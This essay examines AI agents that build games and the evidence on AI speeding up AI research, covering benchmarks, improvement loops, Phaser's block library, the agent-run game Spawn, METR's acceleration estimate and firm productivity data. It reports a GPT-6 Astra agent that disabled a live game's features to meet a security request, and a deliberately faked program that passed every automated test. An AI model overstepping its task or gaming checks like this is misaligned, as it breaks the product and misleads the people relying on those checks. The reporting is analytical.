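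Most of these pipelines end there, before the game has players to learn from. In October, Playgama announced tools meant to let agents analyse, refine and update published games on their own (Smith, 2026, *Playgama launches a suite of tools*). Vibedgames includes a program called "factory", which its developers describe as an autonomous agent that builds a game "and runs it like a studio". That is close to the full claim, but the project's description includes no results for it.

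### How well agents build games

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Game*, made 41 reference games and derived 247 tasks from them. Claude Opus 5 was the best of six models at every kind of task:

| Task | Claude Opus 5 | Second-best model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a game from a short brief | 50.4 | 39.0 |
| Build it from a full design document | 59.7 | 52.7 |
| Complete an unfinished game | 54.1 | 43.1 |
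| Repair a bug that a player reported | 83.5 | 58.1 |
| Move a game from Godot to Unity | 72.4 | 59.9 |

The scores are out of 100. Each kind of task has its own scoring formula, so the table doesn't show exactly how much harder building is than repairing. The best agent did very well once somebody had described the symptom, but in an unattended pipeline an agent has to notice it first.

When Opus 5 built games from a brief, it scored 81 for playability but only 28 for mechanics. Its games ran and responded to the player, but often lacked or changed behaviour that the reference game had. The mechanics score is low partly because the marking is strict. One part of it replays key presses recorded in the reference game, so a good game with a slightly different jump could fail. But missing requirements were also the most common fault in Opus 5's games, at 37% of the problems the researchers classified.

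Agents do worse on harder engine work. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 77 projects in Unity, the most popular engine. The average pass rate was 80.9% on easy tasks and 35.2% on hard ones. These averages include weak models, so the best agents do better. Two other benchmarks cover Unreal Engine, which many large studios use. *CraftBench-UE* (2026) has 70 tasks, and *GameEngineBench* (2026) removes a feature from a working project and has the agent write it again, which typically takes about 390 lines.

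All of these benchmarks compare a game with a specification. *GameCraft-Bench* (2026) comes closer to judging quality. An agent builds one of 140 games and submits recorded key presses that show it off. A model then watches the replays and scores them by a list of criteria that the agent never sees:

score = 0.15 × mechanics + 0.35 × depth + 0.15 × functional visuals + 0.35 × art

A game that doesn't run gets zero. Mao and colleagues found that the score also depends heavily on which recordings of a game are used. They took seven recordings of one boxing game, left the judge's marks unchanged and recalculated the score for every possible selection. It ranged from 20.6 to 60.7. Leaving out two dull training scenes raised the score from 59.1 to 60.7 without any change to the game.

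A second benchmark, GameASG-Bench, runs its own tests instead, and the researchers deliberately fooled it. For a task about a fast-food restaurant, they wrote a 219-line program that shows ten coloured blocks and a moving bar. It has no food, customers or player, but it reports the expected values whenever a test checks them. It passed all 20 checks, while a real game of 803 lines passed 19. A self-improvement loop that used only these checks would have replaced the real game with the fake one.

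Some real games also had faults that the checks missed. In the restaurant game, a rounding error kept the player's savings from ever growing. A person would notice this within minutes, but the test only required that savings not be negative.

Combining methods can give agents decent feedback on whether a game works and looks right, but not on whether it is good to play. Chen, Wei and colleagues compared two automatic judges with people's verdicts on 1,200 details from 100 games. Tests that read the game's internal state caught 94% of the defects, while a model that judged from video caught 75%. A model's scores for appearance agreed fairly well with human ratings of 200 clips.

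### What repeated rounds add

Several teams have built loops on top of these benchmarks. *RSIGame* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to decide what to investigate, another to play, a third to edit the game and a fourth to verify the change. All four share a growing checklist of problems. An outer loop keeps the best version so far and stops when new versions no longer beat it.

With five models in Godot, this raised the average GameCraft-Bench score by 10.7 to 20.3 points, for about a dollar per game. With GPT-5.5, the score rose from 50.3 to 64.5, and nearly half of that gain came from better art. Wu and colleagues also found that simpler loops can level off or make a game worse. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports the same about Play2Code, an earlier system that plays a game and then revises its code. Play2Code helped weak games but added less to stronger ones and could damage good ones.

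Each team reports that its own system is the best, and the scores don't carry over from one test to another. Mao and colleagues ran two rival systems on ten games and got very different results from their developers:

| System | Score in its developers' test | Score in Mao and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive Game Creator | 77.9 | 33.3 |
| RSIGame | 64.5 | 48.3 |
| Play2Evolve | 60.1 | 62.4 |

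The tests used different models and selections of games, and Mao and colleagues gave each rival only one attempt per game. They also had an interest in the outcome. The 77.9 is therefore weak evidence of how the system would do if someone else ran it.

Play2Evolve's longest experiment looks more like compounding. After the first repairs, the system went through three more cycles on ten games. In each cycle, it played the current version of the game, set itself a new goal (such as letting customers haggle in a shop game), and implemented it.

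| Version | Average score | Gain | New functions, compared with those already working |
|---|---|---|---|
| After repairs | 56.6 | | |
| Cycle 1 | 58.2 | +1.6 | 17% |
| Cycle 2 | 59.9 | +1.7 | 14% |
| Cycle 3 | 63.0 | +3.1 | 12% |

The gains in score grew, but three cycles on ten games are too few to establish a trend. In another experiment, replacing the recordings of one unchanged game moved its score by almost 12 points, although the main tests use a procedure meant to limit this. The number of new functions is easier to interpret. A game that started with 100 functions would gain about 17 in the first cycle and about 16 in each of the next two, which is a fixed gain, like the loop in the worked example that adds 5 points per round. Mao and colleagues also report the same averages, to two decimal places, for these ten games and for a group of fifteen in another experiment, so one of the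 descriptions is probably wrong.

That other experiment compared two ways of spending the same budget. Continuing to repair games against the original brief raised the score by 0.04 points, while setting a new goal raised it by 1.62. Once a game roughly matches its brief, the loop evidently runs out of useful repairs, and further progress depends on good ideas for what to add. In this experiment, an agent came up with those ideas. Twelve people watched clips of 30 games and rated the repaired versions 3.27 out of 5 and the versions with a first round of additions 3.67. They didn't play the games, so they could judge visual features such as scenery better than interactive ones such as haggling.

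In all these loops, the game improves while the agent stays almost the same. Wu and colleagues went further and changed the weights of a small open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, by training it on records of successful game development. Its first drafts rose from 37.1 to 48.2 and took about a eleventh of the tokens. The trained model also got more out of the loop:

| Engine | Gain from the loop before training | Gain from the loop after training |
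|---|---|---|
| Godot | 10.7 points | 13.2 points |
| Phaser | 10.2 points | 13.4 points |

Compounding requires a better builder that also gains more from the next round, and few published experiments have produced one. But this model did not improve by itself. Its training material included 2,213 records of GPT-5.5, a stronger model, building games, and another model produced the records of improvements. A model can learn quickly from a stronger one and then stop improving once it has caught up. Wu and colleagues trained the model only once, so nobody knows whether a second round of training, on its own games, would add as much.

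### Phaser's library of tested parts

A company that rents its model can still keep what its agents build. The best candidate for compounding in a commercial game pipeline is the library behind the Phaser Game Agent, which turns one sentence into a browser game. Phaser, which makes a widely used framework for browser games, rebuilt its engine for agents and kept it small because agents make more mistakes when they have too many functions to choose from. It therefore adds new knowledge to the library instead of enlarging the engine.

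The library consists of blocks such as a flying ship, a power-up meter or a boss that fights in phases. Each block contains working code and a list of known pitfalls. A typical pitfall is a laser that keeps an earlier shot's ability to pierce enemies when the game reuses it. Blocks have general names, so an agent can find the ship from one shooter when it builds another. The library grows in five steps:

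1. An agent breaks a well-known game into parts and searches the library for blocks that fit.
2. Agents build the missing parts and test each one in a small playable program.
3. An agent assembles the whole game.
4. A person plays it.
5. The team removes anything specific to that game and publishes the reusable parts.

The fourth step catches problems that tests can't. In one game, the background moved jerkily while the characters moved smoothly. A person noticed this within minutes, and a warning about it is now part of that block. Agents that build games for customers can read the library but can't add to it, so a bad part can't spread unless a person approves it. This protects the library from the kind of false notes that ruined some of the simulated shops, but the library can grow only as fast as people can play the games.

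Phaser says "the compounding is the reward". Its evidence is that the first game had to be built entirely from scratch, while five of the nine major systems in a version of the arcade shooter Gradius came from the library. Building Gradius also led to three improvements to existing blocks.

If the nine systems each take equal work to build from scratch and reusing one takes no work, reuse makes building them at most 9/4, or 2.25, times faster. That is a real saving, but Gradius was a favourable case because the library already had five blocks for shooters, and the agent used all five. It would have found fewer usable blocks for a farming game.

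The saving also has a limit. Once the library covers every system a game needs, another block adds nothing to that game, and the agent still has to connect the parts and create what makes the game different. Phaser designs its blocks to be independent, so an old block helps little in building a new one. The common parts probably come first and the rarer ones save less, as happened with the support answers at Swan. For the saving to compound longer, the library would have to make agents better at producing blocks, perhaps through the lists of pitfalls. Phaser doesn't report whether it does.

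It also publishes no figures showing that later games become cheaper or better. When Phaser Studio (2026) announced the product in July, it said that a first version takes about 15 minutes and that build quality "keeps climbing" as people test more components. A convincing record would list the tokens used, the hours of human testing and the number of faults found for a series of similar games, in the order that agents built them. The company must already have most of this data.

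### A game that agents update every hour

The most autonomous team in this field is the one behind Spawn, which Willison (2026) described on 29 October. Spawn is an online world that players change by talking to an agent called Savi. Willison asked for a castle and then a dragon, and within a few minutes was riding the dragon around the castle. Fewer than ten people work on Spawn, which has been in public testing since February 2026. Its founder, Jacob Sansbury, says that a swarm of agents running on Claude Fable now develops the software autonomously, and he is the only source for the details of how this works.

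The agents change the live program directly and release new versions every hour. About 60% of their work starts from an error, a bug report, a feature request or something odd in the logs. When a player runs into a fault, Savi reports it and another agent decides whether it is a bug. If so, the player usually gets the fix within the hour and a message in the same chat. Most other pipelines lack this player-data stage, and here it ran without a person passing the report along.

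Sansbury says hourly releases also help an agent stay coherent, because it can keep track of only a few hours of work. The team treats an hour without a release as its most serious kind of incident. It can undo a bad change in 30 seconds, and it deliberately breaks things to test the recovery process. These measures reduce much of the reliability problem in the sceptics' arithmetic. An agent can make many mistakes without ruining the product if it can undo its last step and never has to get a thousand steps right in a row. The method suits a game better than a bank, and Willison has trouble imagining it where the stakes are higher.

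Sansbury credits Claude Fable 5, and later 5.1, with making this level of autonomy possible. Claude Opus 5.5 was not quite good enough. So Spawn's progress, like the records on Vending-Bench, came partly from a provider's new model. The team built the rest, including the monitoring and quick rollback.

GPT-6 Astra failed more dramatically. The team asked it to apply the fixes from a security review, and afterwards nothing worked. Astra had turned off the insecure features throughout the product and left a note to turn each one on again after it was repaired. That can be sensible in an emergency, but it effectively shuts down a live game. It would also have scored perfectly on any test that only counted security holes, so a loop needs a second check that the features still work. In this case, the people at Spawn evidently noticed the problem.

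The swarm costs more than $3 million a month in tokens, which Sansbury puts at 30 times the payroll, so the staff must cost about $100,000 a month. Investors are paying at least part of the bill. If each paying player brought in $10 a month, Spawn would need 300,000 of them to pay for the tokens alone. Willison's account gives no revenue or player numbers, so it doesn't show whether the agents bring in more money than they cost.

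Spawn doesn't meet the definition of unattended either. People chose the models, set the rule about hourly releases and ordered the security fixes. Some reports end with the verdict that the design is intentional and "needs a decision", and Sansbury doesn't say who makes that decision.

### Demonstrations, finished games and studios

Agents now routinely produce playable demonstrations in minutes from a single sentence, and Wu and colleagues' loop improves them for about the price of a cup of coffee or less each. The ramble pipeline has produced a collection of them without human help after the first recording.

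A finished game has to work from the title screen to the end and have enough content to keep a stranger playing. There is less evidence that agents can build one, because most tests look at short scenes. Mao and colleagues studied a boxing game with three opponents. The recordings showed fights with all three, but every recording of the second and third opponents started directly in the fight, and both recordings that began at the title screen stopped in the first round. Viewers therefore couldn't tell whether a player who beat the first opponent would advance to the second.

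*Tidewater Cove* is available to anyone on itch.io, but it uses placeholder art and its developer calls it a learning project. Spawn is a much stronger case because strangers can use it and it keeps running while agents rewrite it. However, people use Spawn to make games from their own ideas, so the agents don't have to decide what would be fun.

A profitable studio needs people to choose its games over others and pay for them. The published descriptions of Phaser's agent, the ramble pipeline, *Tidewater Cove* and Spawn contain no sales, player counts or reviews. This is weak evidence that such games don't sell, because developers write these descriptions to explain how the games were made. AI art is also controversial among players, so a studio with a successful agent-made game might not want to disclose how it was made. Sales data from shops such as Steam would be better evidence. Competition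 on Steam is growing. *GameDevBench* counts 1,185 Godot games released there in 2025, up from 770 the year before.

Much of the visible business is in selling tools and platforms for making games. Phaser, Playgama and Spawn all offer them, and Claude Code Game Studios collected 16,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within five days, which measures interest from developers rather than players. In December, Takahashi (2026) reported in *How Jenny Xu became an AI believer, sold Talofa Games* that the founder had sold her studio and now runs Devin for Gaming. A toolmaker can earn money from developers even if most of their games never find players.

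## Does more software output make a better business?

AI laboratories are toolmakers that also use the tool they sell. When Anthropic finishes a better Claude, its engineers use it to build the next one. A shop or a game studio lacks this advantage because it rents the same model as its competitors. If self-improvement leads to business results anywhere, it will most likely be at the laboratories.

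### How much of the research agents do

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts only lines in its production software that it can trace to Claude. Some of the rest came from other automatic tools, so people typed less than 20%. But the figure doesn't show who decided what to build.

An index that Anthropic published in September comes closer to that. It grades each research task on a scale from Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At AL0, no AI is involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it is fully autonomous, from spotting the problem to putting the solution into use.

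In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and agents had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Because the judge is also a Claude model, it may overrate Claude's part. It may also miss corrections that people made in conversation and never wrote down.

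The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change, because a task counts toward the figure only once Claude reaches AL4 on it. If Claude was just below AL4 on many tasks in February, a modest improvement would have been enough to move them over the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September. It said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Such a system may be valuable, but people still direct it, and it can't work unattended. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

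OpenAI's researchers certainly use these agents. A chart from the company that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. At 250 working days, that is $150,000 a year per researcher. It measures what goes into the research, though, and not what comes out. In November, OpenAI was still aiming to have an automated researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

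### Whether the models improve faster

If agents do this much of the work, new models should be improving faster. Anthropic was cautious about this for most of 2026. In its August Risk Report, it said that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. It estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

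The best evidence since then comes from outside researchers at METR, who spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

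METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI added about 0.7, for a speedup of about 1.7 times from AI alone. That is less than a doubling, so Anthropic's September finding of no doubling due to AI could still hold.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. An estimate of 1.1 would leave almost no acceleration to explain. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports two more reservations that METR itself raised. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually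 slow, which would make any later year look fast.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Earlier that year, *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, criticized the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely reliant on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

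The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. thezvi adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But one year's speedup isn't enough to tell whether the gains compound.

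The speedup is also much smaller than other measures of Anthropic's work would suggest:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Speedup Claude achieves on a small model's training code | from about 3 times (May 2025) to about 52 times (April 2026) |
| Staff's estimate of their own productivity, compared with no AI | about 4 times (March 2026), about 12 times (October 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level (second quarter of 2026) |
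| Code commits per engineer | about 5 times the level six months earlier |
| Rate at which models improve | 1.9 times the earlier rate (October 2026) |

These measures have different starting points, so the table is only a rough guide. But the figure is largest for the narrowest task and smallest for what Anthropic sells.

Some of the larger numbers are unreliable. Anthropic says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. It also says that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup on the training code, so the 52-fold speedup is no guide to real training. Infobae reports that METR considered the 12-fold estimate, which came from informal Slack polls, very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

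But part of the difference may be real. An engineer can be several times as productive at their own job while the company speeds up much less.

### One slow step

Amdahl's law can explain such a gap. Suppose a change to a product takes ten hours, eight to write the code and two for a colleague to review it. If agents make the writing ten times faster, the change takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 hours, which is only about 3.6 times faster overall.

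| | Writing | Review | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours | |
| Writing 10 times faster | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.6 times |
| Writing 100 times faster | 0.08 | 2 | 2.08 | 4.8 times |
| Writing 10 times faster, review twice as fast | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 5.6 times |

Even if the agents wrote code instantly, the speedup would only reach fivefold, so from the second row on, halving the review time would increase it more than any further improvement in the agents' coding.

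The same arithmetic can reconcile the 12-fold estimate with the 1.9. If half the work towards a better model went 12 times faster and the other half didn't speed up, the work as a whole would go about 1.8 times faster.

Experiments are plausibly part of the slow half of the work. A training experiment can take days on a fixed set of chips, however quickly an agent writes the code. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

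People's attention is the other candidate. A study of Anthropic's own workforce found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* In a 100-minute session, the agent works for 20 minutes, so doubling its speed would save 10 minutes, while halving the input it needs could save 40. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes one engineer who described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

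Supervising agents, which includes setting them up, directing them and checking their work, also rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. An idle agent costs little, so one person can keep several going and waste less time than the 80% suggests. The limit is then how many agents that person can follow.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too, according to thezvi.

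### How strong the feedback has to be

A modest speedup could still compound if each better model produced a large enough improvement in the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out how large that improvement must be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without growth in outside inputs, such as staff and training compute.

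Their feedback loop has three links:

1. A more capable model increases research effort, because agents do more of the work or make researchers more productive.
2. More research effort produces more efficient algorithms, which reach the same capability with less computing power.
3. More efficient algorithms make the next model more capable.

Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of all three, and the acceleration sustains itself if

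(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so a given percentage increase in effort has brought roughly the same percentage increase in efficiency. For the last link, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. This makes the elasticity 6.5 on the scale they use.

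The middle link is the least known. For the product to exceed 1, this link has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning each extra index point has to raise research effort by about 15%. The extra effort then produces 15% more efficiency, which is worth about one more point, and that point raises research effort by another 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

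The best available estimate is lower, at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025, when AI did not yet clearly help engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% for each, because 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4.

At 9%, a one-point improvement leads to a further 0.6 points, then 0.35, then 0.2, and the total approaches about 2.4 points. The feedback more than doubles the original gain, but the added gains shrink toward zero unless people keep adding researchers or computing power.

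Both the 15% and the 9% are rough. The factor of four is probably too high, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. Most of the estimates for algorithmic progress date from before agents did much research. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), called the calculation "very loose" and a first draft.

The figure is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

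The October polls at Anthropic fit the same pattern. Staff estimated their productivity with the best internal model at twice the level they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Productivity that grows 15% per point doubles in five points, so if the two models are less than five points apart, the polls would put the effect above the 15% threshold. But METR gives such polls very little weight, and an engineer's productivity is only one part of research effort.

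The 1.9 also does not show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches this conclusion with its own model, in which a "reproduction number" above 1 means that improvements amplify each other. Progress can be rapid when the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

Acceleration can also run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares agents to a robot that picks the low apples first. Agents may make many easy improvements quickly, but no new easy ones replace them. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, no agent can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

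AI companies have a second loop, which runs through their customers. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the computing power and data that make the next model better. These companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still fund much of their spending, so for now the loop depends partly on what investors expect the models to earn.

### More code at ordinary firms

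AI laboratories could speed up their research without much effect on anyone else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Agents might keep improving at tasks that can be checked quickly and automatically but remain mediocre at judging a market. Progress on the checkable tasks is enough to keep the laboratories' loop going, but a shop or an insurer needs broad capabilities such as market judgment.

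Agents have clearly raised code output at ordinary firms. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, reached 2.09 times their baseline. But someone still has to accept and release those changes, and customers have to want them.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

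At the upper end of that range, developers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much coding as before. Some of that effort may have made the releases better or bigger, but users didn't download correspondingly more. If total downloads stayed the same, each release got 23% fewer downloads on average.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of business results. A bank's internal software has no downloads, and a better version of a paid product may keep customers without adding downloads. Still, the pattern is the same at Anthropic, where the gains shrink between coding and the finished product.

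Company earnings show even less benefit. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents reporting any effect of AI on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. Gains could have grown at firms that already had some without changing that share. But if agents quickly paid for themselves, this much new adoption should have raised the share.

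A separate survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found even less effect, with nine in ten reporting that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. That period includes years before agents were very useful, so the survey is better evidence about chatbots than about the agents of late 2026.

Firms that use agents heavily are more positive. Anthropic interviewed 58 customers, from dental practices to hedge funds, for a study published on 23 November. According to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, the customers more often found value in handling more work or improving service than in cutting costs. Of 100 internal programs they had built with AI, 80 automated manual work and 20 replaced existing software.

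Only two of the 58 had laid people off because of this automation. About two thirds said they had hired fewer people because of AI, while ten said they had hired more. These are customers of the company that conducted the interviews, so they probably had better experiences than most. Even among them, the typical firm did more with its staff, and the study doesn't describe any firm that operated without staff.

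### Where the extra output gets stuck

Review is the most visible bottleneck, though agents can do some of it. When Anthropic ran an automated Claude reviewer over its past code changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier website failures. That is valuable, since skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs. But a firm that relied on this reviewer alone would still have released the other two thirds.

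A company that speeds up its reviews still has to decide what to build. Anthropic reports a surge in ideas, tools and projects among its staff, far more than it can pursue. It also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research session. When researchers had taken a wrong turn, another Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than theirs in 64% of cases. When the researchers had chosen well, models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. An agent can therefore help a researcher who has taken a wrong turn, but replacing every human choice with the agent's would often make good decisions worse.

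Choosing a product is harder than choosing an experiment because the results take longer. A firm that can build ten products for the price of one could try them all and see which ones sell, if testing them is cheap. But each product needs visitors before the firm can tell whether it sells, and agents haven't made it cheaper to attract them.

That makes distribution the next obstacle, as it was in the unattended trials. Cheaper software may raise the cost of reaching customers, since more firms would compete for the same advertising space and search results. A company with a well-known brand or a large sales team may therefore gain more from coding agents than a new firm whose only advantage is writing software quickly.

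The last limit is demand. GitHub recorded about a billion commits (saved changes) in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a rate of about 14 billion a year. These figures overstate the growth in software, because agents save their work often and in small pieces. But people have no more time to use software than they had in 2025, and an accountant who needs one invoicing program won't pay for three.

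Even when demand is limited, a firm can raise its profit by producing the same amount at lower cost. Suppose a company with $10 million in sales spends $2 million on writing software and $7 million on everything else, which leaves a profit of $1 million. If agents did the same programming for $200,000, profit would rise to $2.8 million with no new customers. The company couldn't repeat that gain, because it would have only $200,000 of programming costs left to cut.

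The company may also not keep the gain. Its competitors can rent the same agents and cut their prices, so that most of the benefit goes to customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots, and estimated that users gain substantially more than AI companies earn. Agents can therefore be very useful to society without making the firms that use them more profitable.

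### Time to reorganise

Defenders of the agents reply that these figures were collected too early. Firms usually start by giving a new tool to people who keep working as before. The larger gains come later, when the firm redesigns the work around the tool. Until then, it pays for the software and deals with the disruption.

There are some signs that companies are reorganizing as they adopt AI. One law firm in Anthropic's study let AI write first drafts and found that its junior lawyers no longer learned by drafting, so it had to add a step in which a junior and a senior lawyer correct the AI's draft together. The extra step took time and probably reduced the initial saving, but it may leave the firm with better lawyers. Anthropic now looks for different skills when it hires, and junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of its technical hires. Its managers write code again and make twice as many commits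 as before.

McKinsey's figures are consistent with a delay, because many of the large firms now scaling up agents began within the past year. Anthropic also suggests that firms may get better at finding and removing bottlenecks, and that this may become their most important skill. If it does, gains could arrive suddenly. In the ten-hour example, a firm that made its writing ten times faster while its reviews stayed slow would need only one more change to go from 3.6 times faster overall to 5.6 times.

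But a delay can't account for everything. Anthropic has reorganised around agents about as thoroughly as any company, has unlimited access to the best models and employs the people who know them best. Even there, commits rose fivefold while the rate of progress less than doubled, on a measure that favours tasks agents are good at. An ordinary firm may do no better, even if it reorganises perfectly.

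The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey predict, on average, that AI will raise their firm's productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. They may well be too pessimistic, as Greenblatt was about progress at Anthropic. Still, a business that improved by 5% a round would exceed their three-year forecast in its first round.
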